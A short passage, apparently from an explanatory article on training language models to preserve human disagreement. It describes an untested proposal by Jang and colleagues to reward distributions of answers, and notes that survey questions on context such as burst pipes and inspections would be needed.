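Jang and colleagues propose a similar approach for the later stages of training, which would penalize departures from a stated distribution and reward whole groups of answers rather than single ones. They have not tested either idea. Both would restore disagreement about the questions in the training data. To keep judgments sensitive to context as well, the surveys would need separate questions about burst pipes and inspections, because a model trained only on answers to a question about notice that gives no context could learn to behave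 like Model C.
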